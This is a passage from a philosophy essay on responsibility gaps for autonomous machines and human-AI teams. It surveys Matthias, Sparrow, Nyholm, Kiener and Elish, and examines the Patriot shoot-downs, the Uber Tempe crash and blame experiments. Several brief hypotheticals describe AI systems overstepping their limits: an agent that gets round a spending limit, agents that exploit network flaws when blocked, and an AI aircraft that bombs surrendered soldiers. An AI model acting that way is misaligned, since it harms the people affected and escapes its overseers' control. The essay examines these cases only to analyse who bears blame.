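Much depends on how much control responsibility requires. Matthias accepts that engineers may be able to prove that the lift will eventually keep waiting times low on average, but he says such statistics cannot settle who is responsible for a particular failure. Yet we often blame people who knew only the odds, such as a drunk driver who could not predict whether they would hit anyone. In a footnote, Matthias allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, but he calls this "a different point". A critic can reply that it is the main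 point, because it shows how people can be responsible for a harm without having controlled the behaviour that caused it.

The same reply applies to Matthias's medical example, a program that looks for lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist. Its makers accepted more false alarms so that it would hardly ever miss a cancer. Matthias says that the programmer did the best he could, so we cannot justly hold him responsible for a false alarm. That may be a good defence of the programmer's choice, but it was still a person's choice, and he can explain it to a patient who spent weeks in needless fear.

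In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applies a version of the argument to weapons. He imagines an aircraft controlled by an artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. The AI makes no mistake about the facts and has a reason for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. The same act by a human pilot would be a war crime.

Sparrow considers whether we could put the programmers, the commander or the machine on trial. He thinks the programmers are not to blame unless they were negligent, because a machine that learns from experience may make choices they neither predicted nor encouraged. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do. The commander accepted a risk by sending the aircraft, just as an officer does by firing artillery shells that may land off target. But if the machine really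 chooses its own targets, the commander's orders do not determine what it does, and at some point it becomes unfair to blame the commander. Sparrow argues that we could hold the machine responsible only if we could punish it, and we could punish it only if it could suffer in a way that might move us to sympathy. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls the resulting case against such weapons the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection.

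Matthias wants society to adapt to the gap, but Sparrow concludes that armies should not use weapons that create one. He holds that a war can be just only if someone can answer for the deaths in it, since even an enemy's relatives are entitled to know who was responsible for the killing and why. He compares these weapons to child soldiers, who make decisions their commanders do not control but are too young to be fully responsible for them.

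Sparrow's argument concerns future machines, and he thought the weapons of 2007 raised no new problem of this kind. It is hard to say when the problem would begin, because the commander's excuse depends on the claim that an autonomous machine "could" attack an unintended target, in a stronger sense than a shell could. Sparrow admits that the nature of this "could" must remain "somewhat mysterious".

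### Did the machine act on its own?

Supporters of human-machine teaming dispute step 4, the claim that some behaviour comes from the machine itself. People decided that the lift should keep learning after installation, what it should optimise, and whether someone stuck on the 34th floor would have a button to call for help. Supporters therefore see the lift's behaviour as part of an arrangement that people had made.

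The correction is fair, but it does not defeat the argument. Matthias could give up step 4 and still say that no person had enough control over what the lift did that morning. To close the gap, a supporter of teaming must show that people's part in the arrangement gave them the kind of control that makes blame fair.

In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, Nyholm (2017) tries to show this, drawing on Bradshaw and colleagues and on Mindell. He accepts that a driverless car has functional agency and can follow rules. But he argues that it acts under the authority of people who can stop it or change it, and that it cannot discuss the reasons for what it does.

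Nyholm compares the car to a small child. A child who plays with toys while a parent watches is acting on its own. But a child who rakes leaves because a parent told it to, with the parent checking the result, is taking part in something the parent leads, even if the child does most of the work. The car resembles the child with the rake, because a passenger chooses the destination, and lawmakers and engineers set the rules. If an adult started and supervised a bank robbery in which a child held the gun, we would hold the adult responsible. Nyholm argues that the people who start, supervise and manage a machine's work are likewise responsible for what it does. He adds that unpredictability alone is no excuse, because if someone chooses to use a device that they know is dangerous and behaves at random, we can sensibly hold them responsible for the harm.

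Nyholm looks at two crashes from 2016 to work out which people are responsible. After one of Google's test cars hit a bus in California, the company said it bore "some responsibility". After a Tesla on autopilot hit a lorry and the man in the car died, Tesla said the customer was always in control and responsible. Nyholm thinks each answer can make sense, depending on whether the person in the car or the company's engineers supervised the car. He suggests asking who can start and stop the machine, whose preferences it follows, who can best observe what it does, and who understands roughly how it works. He leaves open what to do when these are different people.

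One objection is that all of this could be true even if the machine were not a collaborator. If a car cannot share a goal in the full sense, we can say that people are responsible for how they use it, as with any other dangerous instrument. Nyholm's conclusion would then be right, but the argument for it would not need the idea of teamwork.

The meaning of "supervise" causes more trouble. In Nyholm's version of the Tesla case, the driver would take over if necessary, but crashes happen when the driver does not. Bainbridge's evidence on vigilance suggests that some drivers could not have stayed alert however hard they tried. Engineers supervise in another sense, since they can update the software after a crash to prevent the next one. If supervising requires a real chance to intervene, it is often missing when a machine does harm. Counting anyone who could change the machine later would give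 almost every machine a supervisor, and we would learn little about who deserves blame.

Nyholm accepts that real responsibility gaps could appear if people lost control of a machine and could not stop it, but he distinguishes such cases from the cars and military robots he discusses. An AI agent that exceeds its limits for an hour before anyone notices falls between the two, because its developers have temporarily lost control of it but can still stop it when they find out.

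### Three readings of "only people are held responsible"

Bradshaw and colleagues wrote that only people are held responsible and that only people delegate authority to machines. They explained the first claim by saying that only people can be "problem holders". This first claim could be a description of what institutions do, a truth about the concept of responsibility, or a rule we ought to keep.

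As a description of practice, the claim that only people are held responsible is roughly accurate, because courts do not put software on trial. But people also hold companies responsible, and a company is not a person in the everyday sense. Practice has varied too, as courts in medieval Europe sometimes tried pigs for killing children. The claim that only people delegate is less accurate than it used to be, because an AI agent can now divide up a job and pass parts of it to other agents, along with the permissions they need. A defender of that claim can reply that a person allowed the agent to do so.

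Even if the report is accurate, it doesn't show that the practice is fair. It also doesn't count against Matthias, because if only people take the blame, there could still be cases where nobody does.

Sparrow thinks the idea of a responsible being that is not human makes sense. He doubts that there will ever be a machine that really suffers and makes the same moral claims on us as a person, but he says that such a machine would be responsible for its actions. So on his account, the concept of responsibility does not rule out machines, but machines lack what they would need to be responsible.

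Nyholm uses a different test, under which a responsible agent must be able to understand criticism of its conduct and either defend or change that conduct. The self-driving cars of 2017 could not do this. A current language model can produce a defence of its plan and revise the plan when a user objects, so the dispute is now about whether the model understands the criticism, and its behaviour may not settle that.

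Oimann and Tollon (2024) argue that people who debate responsibility gaps often talk past each other because they have not said whether they think being responsible or being held responsible comes first. On one view, we should hold people responsible because they already are responsible. On the other, being responsible consists in being someone our practices treat as responsible. If the practice comes first, it is harder to separate a report of how people assign responsibility from a claim about what responsibility is, and a society that changed its practices enough might make a machine responsible.

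There are good reasons for a rule that only people can be held responsible. Manufacturers and owners cannot shift blame onto their machines, and victims can turn to someone who can explain and make amends. But a rule against blaming machines is easily confused with a rule that we must find a person to blame for every harm. The first rule is sensible as long as no machine meets the conditions for responsibility. If a machine did meet them, the rule would be unjust to people who took the blame in the machine's place. The second is already unjust, because it would lead us to punish people for things they could not control. Sparrow feared this would happen to officers in charge of autonomous weapons.

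Bradshaw and colleagues' wording supports the ban but not the demand. Their claim is easier to defend as a ban than as a report or a conceptual truth.

### Is delegating authority enough for blame?

If people alone can delegate authority to machines, it may seem that whoever delegated it is to blame for how the machine used it. An office manager might let an AI agent spend up to £500 a week on supplies. The table gives four ways this could go wrong.

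| | She could have foreseen this kind of harm | Nobody could have foreseen it |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent stays within its authority** | It orders a cleaning fluid that has made her staff ill before. She is to blame for not ruling it out. | It orders a fluid from a reputable supplier that turns out to contain a poison. She is not to blame, but she owes her staff an explanation and help. |
| **The agent exceeds its authority** | Its developer had warned that it sometimes overspends, and she put no limit on the payment card. She is to blame for that. | It gets round a limit that the bank had tested thoroughly. She is not to blame for the spending, but she will be if she learns of it and does nothing. |

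She delegated the same authority in all four cases but is to blame for the harm in only two, so delegating is not sufficient for blame. The lower left case shows that she cannot always excuse herself by saying the agent exceeded its authority, since a careful manager takes precautions against that. Whether she is to blame depends mainly on whether she could have foreseen the kind of harm and taken a reasonable step to prevent it. When she is to blame, it is for her own omission, such as failing to limit the card.

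Who is responsible can depend on how broadly we describe the harm. Nobody may have been able to foresee that an agent would exploit a particular flaw in a computer network, but the developer may have known that agents look for flaws when something blocks them. Once a company publishes an account of such an incident, other companies will find it harder to claim they didn't know of the risk.

If the manager hires a qualified accountant who steals from the firm, we blame the accountant, and we blame the manager only if she was careless in choosing or checking him. If an AI agent moves the money instead, her share of the blame does not grow. What remains of the responsibility gap is the accountant's share, which now belongs to nobody unless someone else, such as the developer, was at fault.

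This remaining gap is narrower than the one Matthias described, because it covers only blame for the act itself. People can still be to blame for delegating carelessly, and they have duties to explain and repair the harm.

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose filling the gap in advance by letting a person of sufficiently high standing, such as a general, accept "blank check" responsibility for whatever a military robot does. This would settle who must answer for the robot's actions and perhaps resign over them. It would not make the general guilty of something nobody could have prevented, just as a father who promises to pay for any windows his son breaks is not guilty of breaking them. But if the general accepted responsibility without finding out what the robot was likely to do, we could blame him for accepting it.

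### Can people design the gap away?

Merel Noorman and Deborah Johnson argued in 2014 that writers on military robots treat autonomy as a black box, which hides the decisions people make during development. These include which tasks the robot may do alone, how much its behaviour may vary, how to test it and who must approve its use. Noorman and Johnson concluded that technological progress does not make a responsibility gap inevitable. Whether someone can answer for a robot depends on how people design it and organise the work around it, and people can refuse to use a robot for which nobody could answer.

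This is a good reply to Matthias's claim that society has no realistic alternative. A lift company can limit how far its lifts may change their own settings, and a building's owner can refuse to buy a lift without such limits. But the people with the most power over these arrangements may use it to protect themselves. A manufacturer might write a contract that makes the operator responsible for everything the machine does. Everyone would then know who was responsible, but the arrangement could still be unfair if the operator could not have prevented the harm. We therefore need a standard for judging responsibility practices, and the usual conditions of control, knowledge and freedom provide one.

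### Spreading responsibility over people and things

Other writers doubt that we should look only at individual people. The philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes technological artefacts as "active mediators" that help shape what people perceive and do. A search engine, for instance, affects what people read by ranking results.

F. Allan Hanson went further in 2009, arguing that the agent behind an action is often an "extended agency" that includes both people and things, and that moral responsibility belongs to the whole. In 2016 Floridi addressed harms that result from many small actions, none of them wrong by itself. He proposed assigning full responsibility by default to everyone in the network that produced such a harm, whatever they intended. He called this "faultless responsibility", and its purpose is to get people to change the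 network.

Verbeek's claim is the most modest of these and the easiest to accept. A symbol on a screen can change what a soldier believes and therefore what the soldier does. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that artefacts do not determine how people act, and that people often use them in ways their designers did not foresee. A misleading symbol may excuse the soldier and may lead us to its designer, but we gain nothing by blaming the symbol.

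Hanson's proposal has a more serious problem. A whole that consists of a soldier and a missile launcher can apologise or do better next time only through the soldier and the people who run the army. If we blame the whole, we must either divide the blame among people or leave it with nobody. Fritz, Brandt and colleagues reject the claim, made by some defenders of machine agency, that we must describe AI systems as agents to understand how technology affects such interactions. Even if the claim were true, describing them as functional agents would be enough.

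Floridi avoids Hanson's problem by assigning responsibility to each participant. A person who took every precaution may object that they did nothing wrong. Floridi can agree, since he does not claim they were at fault, but then his proposal does not tell us whom to blame.

### Too many responsible people

When many people have contributed to a harm, it can be hard to work out who was responsible for what. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the two 737 MAX crashes as an example. It differs from a responsibility gap because many people may be responsible, even if we cannot easily identify them. *Uncovering the gap* argues that the responsibility gap in AI comes down to this older problem, unless we accept that a collective can be responsible in its own right.

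Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that AI leaves us with too many responsible people rather than too few. He is concerned with answerability, which means that others can reasonably ask a person to explain and justify what they did. On his account, a person is answerable for a harm, even if they were not at fault, if they caused or contributed to it and already had a duty to guard against that type of harm.

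Kiener's model is the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who kills a child through bad luck. The driver is not to blame, but he would wrong the parents if he told them the accident had nothing to do with him. He owes them an account of what happened and an assurance that he took care. Kiener supports this with the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that a reason remains even when we fail to act on it. Parents who were going to take their children to the beach but could not still have a reason to take them the next day, or at least to apologise.

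Kiener then describes a crash on a foggy day. Carol designed software that speeds up a driverless car when the road is clear, but it occasionally mistakes a brief gap in the fog for clear conditions. Dan, the owner, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip less well on wet roads. The car speeds up in a gap, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. Carol and Dan both contributed to the crash, and both had a duty to guard against crashes, so both are answerable for it. Dan's part does not halve Carol's answerability, because responsibility is not a fixed amount to be divided between them.

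Testers, interface designers, regulators and company executives may have contributed too. There are too many people to question, but picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. Kiener suggests that a person who volunteers to take responsibility could help to solve this dilemma, because others could then hold that person answerable without unfairly singling anyone out.

The obvious objection is that answerability is not blame, so the gap in blame remains. Kiener replies that a gap exists only if something is missing and we need it. He challenges his critics to explain why we would also need blame if we had a fair and workable way of making people answer. He still allows for blame where their answers reveal a fault. But victims often want to know whether anyone did wrong, and they might not find out from forty people who each honestly say they did their best.

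Answerability can also be a poor guide to fault. In another of Kiener's examples, Dan's settings make the car speed up and crash, but a malfunction in Carol's backup system would have caused the same crash a moment later. Kiener says that only Dan has to answer for the crash, because the backup did not cause it. If we add that Carol had been careless and Dan had not, only Dan would still owe the victims an answer, even though Carol was the one at fault. Kiener's view is therefore most useful for deciding whom to question first.

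### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that uses radar to track aircraft and missiles. Its computers can classify a target and, in some modes, fire at it without a command from the crew. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both men on board. Ten days later, a Patriot shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

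A British Ministry of Defence board of inquiry investigated the loss of the Tornado, and the ministry published its findings in 2004. The Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on radar. The Patriot crew saw a symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. The system sent an electronic request for identification and received no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in what they believed was self-defence.

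The board found causes that arose long before that minute. The criteria for classifying a target as an anti-radiation missile were very broad, because they had to cover many missiles from around the world. Instructors had taught Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system, and had given them little practice in recognising false alarms. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked a full picture of the aircraft around them. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

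John Hawley, an engineering psychologist with the US Army, studied the Patriot's failures in this war. Bradshaw and colleagues cited his work with Anna Mares when warning about software that fails outside the conditions it was designed for. Hawley later co-wrote *Myths of automation and their implications for military procurement* (Hoffman, Sarter and colleagues, 2018) with three other critics of automation. They argue that operators of automated weapons gain new tasks and need thorough training. This draws attention to the officials who buy such systems and plan the training.

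The table applies the philosophers' views to the Tornado.

| View | Whom to hold responsible | For what |
|---|---|---|
| Matthias | The army as operator, or the manufacturer if the broad criteria were a defect | Using or supplying a machine whose rules people had fixed in advance |
| Sparrow | The commander who ordered the battery's use | Accepting the risk that it would hit the wrong target, as with artillery |
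| Nyholm | Commanders and engineers, and the crew so far as they could supervise | Starting, supervising and managing the battery's work |
| Noorman and Johnson | Those who settled the design, the training and the rules for firing | Creating a practice in which a crew had a minute to check a computer's judgement |
| Hanson | The crew and the battery as one extended agency | The shooting |
| Floridi | By default, everyone whose actions contributed | The deaths, without any accusation of fault |
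| Kiener | Everyone who contributed and had a duty to guard against friendly fire | Explaining their part to the families |

The Patriot misclassified a Tornado as a missile using criteria that people had written, not criteria it had learned, so the case is not a responsibility gap of the kind Matthias described. It is closer to a problem Sparrow raised about fighter pilots who rely on a computer to tell friend from foe. He pointed out that even when a person makes the final decision, we have to ask who is responsible for the information behind it.

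Nyholm's questions lead to several different people here. The crew could stop the system, but they relied mainly on its screen to see the sky. The engineers understood how it classified targets but were not there. The system's behaviour followed the preferences of whoever had approved the criteria and the rules for firing.

The crew have to answer for firing, since they pressed the button and could have waited. But there is little reason to blame them, because they had a minute to act, believed a missile was about to hit them, and did what their instructors had taught them. The people who approved the criteria and the training were not under that pressure, so they are better candidates for blame if they knew, or should have known, that the system might mistake friendly aircraft for missiles. The board's findings show that the arrangement was poor, but not what any particular official knew.

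By the second shoot-down, commanders could less easily plead ignorance, because they had known since 23 March that a Patriot battery could kill friendly aircrew. They had a duty to do what they could to prevent another such death. But they also had to protect their troops from Iraqi missiles, so switching the batteries off would have been risky. Whether they were to blame for the death of the F/A-18's pilot depends on what else they could have changed in the ten days between the shoot-downs.

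## Whom do people blame when a human-machine team does harm?

The Patriot crew probably deserved little blame for shooting down the Tornado, but people may still have blamed them, because blame depends on what observers notice and believe. Observers can blame an operator who could not have prevented the harm, or overlook a manager who could have. Researchers study whom people blame by reviewing real accidents and by asking people to judge invented ones.

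### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest operator can take the moral and legal blame despite having had little control over what the system did. Engineers design a car's crumple zone to absorb the force of a crash and protect the people inside. The operator can similarly absorb the blame and protect the technology's reputation, even if no one planned it.

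One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. Maintenance workers trying to clear a pipe accidentally cut off water that carried heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut itself down as designed, but a relief valve then stuck open and cooling water drained out. Backup water could not get in because workers had left other valves closed after a test two days earlier, and no indicator in the control room showed this. The operators had to infer the level of cooling water from a separate tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the reactor's core melted.

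Elish does not deny that the operators made the accident worse, but engineers had designed a control room that hid the state of the plant, and managers had tolerated the clogged pipe for weeks to avoid shutting the reactor down. Newspapers, relying on press releases from the plant's management, the governor's office and the federal regulator, mostly reported "human error", meaning the operators' errors and not the designers'. A presidential commission described the problems as systemic, but still wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures".

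Elish finds the same pattern in American coverage of Air France 447, which concentrated on the pilots' confusion. Reporters mentioned only late in their stories that Airbus already knew the speed probes could ice up and had begun to replace them. She traces part of the problem to official rules. American regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for an aircraft, however much of the flight the autopilot controls. Regulators also certify an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a set amount of time to take over. If the pilot then cannot cope, only the pilot has failed by the regulators' standards.

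Operators do not always take the blame. After the Therac-25 machine gave patients overdoses of radiation, the *New York Times* blamed a "Computer Mistake" in a 1986 headline. Elish points out that the technicians could tell the machine had malfunctioned only when patients reported pain. The overdoses also became public only after months of inquiries, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. She therefore expects operators to become crumple zones mainly after accidents that make the news before anyone has worked out the causes.

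These histories show that the pattern exists but not how common it is, since Elish picked cases that illustrate it and quotes only a few headlines for each. A better test would cover every accident of one kind over several years. One group of researchers would judge how much control each operator had, and another would record whom the press and the courts blamed. Both are needed because someone is a moral crumple zone only if people blamed them *and* they had too little control to deserve it. In the best-known death involving a self-driving car, the blame is much easier to show than the lack of control.

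### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The American public broadcaster KPBS (2019) identifies her as Elaine Herzberg, aged 49. The car was a Volvo running software developed by the ride-hailing company Uber. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

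The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, reconstructed the last few seconds from the car's data and cameras. The table is based on the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Drives itself at about 45 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
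| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg, but does not classify her as a pedestrian | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Registers that a collision is imminent, and holds back the brakes for one second | Still looking down |
| About 1 | Still holding back the brakes | Looks up at the road |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and starts to slow gradually | Has not yet taken control |
| 0.02 | Still moving at about 39 mph | Starts to steer left |

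The software kept changing its classification of Herzberg between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. Each time, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. Uber's engineers had also not allowed for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. They had added the one-second delay to stop the car from braking hard at false alarms and to give the operator time to take over. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if that could prevent the crash altogether, and by then braking was too late to prevent it.

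Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars might interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's path, assuming perfect sensors. The factory system avoided her in 17 of them and cut the speed at impact to below 10 mph in the other three.

The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she spent about a third of the driving time looking down. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. But the investigators concluded that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, and get worse at it as the automation becomes more reliable.

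Uber had done little about this weakness. About five months before the crash, it had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, while Cruise, a competitor, used two, according to Fortune (2019). Cameras filmed Uber's operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones. Nobody at Uber appears to have checked this operator's recordings before the crash.

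The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight of its operators, Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. These findings are not a ranking of blame, since the NTSB does not assign fault and the law bars the use of its reports as evidence in suits for damages.

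The consequences differed for the operator, the company and the state. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks, on undisclosed terms. In 2019 the county prosecutor reviewing the case said there was no basis for criminal charges against the company. In 2020 a grand jury charged the operator with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years' probation. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests eight days after the crash. The NTSB recommended that the state review companies' safety plans before letting them test cars, and noted that Arizona had still not set up such a process by late 2019.

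The operator was only partly a moral crumple zone. An *Observer* column on the blog Memex puts her in the same position as the Three Mile Island operators and the Air France pilots, but they were watching their instruments and misunderstood them, while she was not watching the road. She could have prevented the death, and she was breaking a rule that existed to prevent such deaths, so some of the blame was fair.

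The case fits Elish's concern better as evidence that people overlook those further from an accident than as evidence that they blame innocent operators. Early in the investigation, Tempe's police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault. Yet Uber's managers knew that some operators used their phones, and they had months to act, while the operator had a few seconds. The decision not to charge Uber does not show that its managers were morally blameless, because a prosecutor may have good legal reasons not to charge a company, such as the difficulty of proving a particular crime.

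### Four experiments about a bank

A single crash can't show how people would have divided the blame if the car had been a second human driver, but experimenters can make that kind of comparison by changing one partner and keeping the rest of the story the same. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) did so in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, using four studies with 1,801 people in total.

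Some participants read about two employees who assess loan applications as a team at a bank, and others read about an employee who does this with an AI system. An audit finds the team responsible for an error, but nothing in the story indicates which member made it. Participants used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how responsible one human member was. That person was the participant in some versions and someone else in others.

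| Study (participants) | Error | Person judged | Score with an AI partner | Score with a human partner | Difference | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (302) | Discrimination | Participant | 47.8 | 40.8 | 7.0 | 0.24 |
| 2 (602) | Falsified client finances | Someone else | 64.6 | 51.4 | 13.2 | 0.71 |
| 2 | Wrong file numbers | Someone else | 65.0 | 53.8 | 11.1 | 0.60 |
| 3 (296) | Loans that clients could not repay | Participant | 58.9 | 48.5 | 10.4 | 0.52 |
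| 4 (601) | Discrimination | Someone else | 64.1 | 55.1 | 9.0 | 0.40 |
| 4 | Discrimination | Participant | 55.6 | 45.3 | 10.3 | 0.46 |

The effect size *d* is Hedges' *g* without the correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The paper's summary table gives the largest difference as 14.2 points, but 13.2 agrees with the averages in its text and with its later calculations.

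In all six comparisons, participants put more responsibility on the person whose partner was an AI. They did so even when judging themselves, although people usually try to deflect blame. They still held themselves less responsible than they held others (see the two rows for Study 4). In Study 2, it made no clear difference whether the team had falsified clients' finances or only mixed up file numbers.

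People disagreed a lot, which the averages don't show. In the case of the falsified finances, the answers about the human-AI team were about twice as spread out as those about the two employees. Most people seem to have split the responsibility fairly evenly between the two employees, whom they could not tell apart, but they disagreed about how much an AI could bear.

Nyilasy and colleagues' main explanation is that people see the AI as having less autonomy, meaning less freedom to decide how to do the work. Participants in Study 2 also rated which team member had more autonomy. With an AI partner, their ratings moved 17.6 points towards the human. Each extra point of autonomy went with about 0.3 points more responsibility. Multiplying the two gives about 5.3 points, or 44 per cent of the total effect of 12.2 points. Perceived autonomy does not explain the other 6.8 points.

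The researchers tested two possible explanations for how participants divided responsibility. In Study 3, they tested whether participants took responsibility to compensate for feeling that the AI threatened their self-worth, but participants did not feel significantly more threatened by an AI partner than by a human colleague. In Study 4, they asked participants to rate their partner's mental abilities, such as telling right from wrong and making plans. Participants rated the AI much lower than the human colleague, but these ratings did not predict how they divided responsibility.

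The evidence for the role of autonomy is weaker than it appears from the arithmetic, because participants rated autonomy after they had assigned responsibility. Those who had already blamed the employee may have rated the employee as freer to match. The researchers also never varied how much freedom the AI had, which they could do by telling half of the participants that the AI could approve loans without asking anyone.

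The studies have other limits, most of which Nyilasy and colleagues acknowledge. Participants imagined the situation, and every story was about bank loans. The researchers did not preregister the studies by publishing their analysis plans before collecting the data, although they have since released the data. One of the three responsibility questions in Study 2 asked who should take most of the punishment. A bank cannot fine or dismiss an AI in the usual sense, so this question may have pushed the scores towards the human whatever participants thought about the error.

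Nyilasy and colleagues argue that an even split would have been the rational answer, since participants had no reason to suspect either member. But if a machine cannot be morally responsible, as most philosophers in this debate hold, the employee is the only team member who could be. That makes it more surprising that participants gave the AI about 35 points in Study 2. However, an employee who had no means of catching the AI's mistake may deserve no blame, and the responsibility may lie with whoever chose the AI. The experiments cannot show which answer was fair.

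### Why other studies seem to disagree

Research on cars supports the finding that people blame the human partner more. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked participants about crashes in which a car with two drivers killed a pedestrian. One driver was in charge and the other could step in, and either could be a person or a machine. If only one made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether it was the person or the machine. If a person and a machine both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less.

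By contrast, Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021) found in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* that participants blamed automated cars more than human drivers who made mistakes in the same situations. The two results are compatible. People may expect more of a machine than of a human driver when they judge each separately, but still blame the person more when they have to divide the blame between partners.

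Blame also depends on whether the person judging had a part in the decision. In *Blame It on the Self-Driving Car*, Gill (2020) found that people considered harm to a pedestrian more acceptable if an automated car made the choice than if they were driving themselves, and that they assigned the responsibility to the car. A passenger in such a car doesn't drive, whereas the bank employees in Nyilasy and colleagues' stories had the job of assessing the loans, and someone with a role in the work can less easily attribute the harm to the machine.

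People probably also put more blame on whoever had the last chance to act, though this cannot easily explain the bank studies. In Tempe, Uber had made the operator the final safeguard, so her failure was the easiest to see. Participants in the bank studies did not know who had acted last, yet they still put more responsibility on the human partner of an AI. They may have assumed that the employee was supposed to check the AI's work, as would be normal in many offices. A researcher could test this by stating in the story that the AI had checked the employee's work.

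Few experiments have looked at how responsible people feel when they make the decisions themselves. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) had military cadets play drone operators who decided whether to attack when doing so risked harming bystanders. The cadets reported feeling less responsible when an AI advised them than when they had no AI advice.

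This finding and the apparently opposite one by Nyilasy and colleagues may both be right, because the cadets' alternative to using an AI was to decide without one, while the bank employee's was to work with a human colleague. Any partner may reduce a person's sense of responsibility, and a human partner may reduce it more. For instance, someone might rate their own responsibility at 56 with an AI and 45 with a colleague, as in Study 4, and at 80 (an invented number) when working alone. An experiment with all three conditions would test this explanation.

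What people say about responsibility may also differ from how they behave when money is involved. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, gave people a chance to earn more by having a machine misreport die rolls. People cheated more when they could set the machine a general goal than when they had to tell it exactly what to report. They may have felt less responsible for a lie they had not spelled out, but the experiment measured cheating, so this is only one possible explanation. The result still suggests caution in interpreting the answers of Nyilasy and colleagues' participants, who lost nothing by accepting responsibility.

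### Does calling a machine a teammate shift the blame?

None of these experiments answers this question. Nyilasy and colleagues described both pairs as teams, so the word "team" cannot explain the difference between them. They argue that teamwork leads people to think about roles and constraints instead of simply blaming the AI. To test that, they would have needed another group of participants who read about the same AI described as a tool.

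Calling a machine a "teammate" could move blame in either direction. The label may make the machine sound more independent, which would move blame from the person to the machine. If autonomy affects responsibility as strongly as Study 2 suggests, a label that moved perceived autonomy 10 points towards the machine would lower the person's responsibility score by about 3 points. But the word may also remind people that teams have leaders and that the person probably leads this one, which would move blame towards the person. Both effects could occur at once and cancel out.

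An experimenter could give everyone the same story about the same AI, call it a teammate for half of the participants and a tool for the rest, and separately vary who has the final say. The sample would have to be large, because a shift of 3 points is small compared with the spread of about 23 points in answers about human-AI teams in Study 2. An 80 per cent chance of detecting that shift would require more than 900 people for each label, whereas Nyilasy and colleagues recruited about 150 for each version of their stories. The experiment would be better still if participants assessed real applications with the AI and stood to lose part of their pay when observers held them responsible for an error.

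## How can a team be arranged so that someone can fairly answer for it?

An organisation that does not want its operators to become moral crumple zones has to prepare before anything goes wrong. At least one person should understand the system, be able to influence it, and know that others will ask them to explain what it does.

### Tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. Campaigners and many governments agreed that people should keep such control over lethal force, but designers and policymakers had no detailed theory of what it was. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to supply one, starting from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of when people are responsible for ordinary actions. In that theory, a person controls an action if the process behind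 it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Someone with agoraphobia fails the first condition if he sees a stranger in trouble in the street and knows he should help, but still can't go out. Someone who acts on ideas that a brainwasher implanted fails the second.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended the two conditions to people and machines working together. The first, tracking, requires the whole system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design or use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The system must also be able to respond correctly if the facts or the reasons change. If a commander wants to spare children, the weapon must hold its fire whenever children are present, including in surroundings unlike the test range.

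One system that fails is an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies. It seemed to work well, but it relied on the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have classed a husky in the snow as a wolf. A military example comes from the Falklands War, in which a British naval defence system reportedly classed an incoming Argentine Exocet missile as friendly because Britain's allies used the same type.

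Tracking is a property of the whole arrangement, not of the machine alone. A driverless car that cannot deal safely with pedestrians can still meet the tracking condition if engineers give it lanes that pedestrians cannot enter. The car recognises people no better than before, but the separate lanes keep pedestrians safe, as the designers' concern for them requires.

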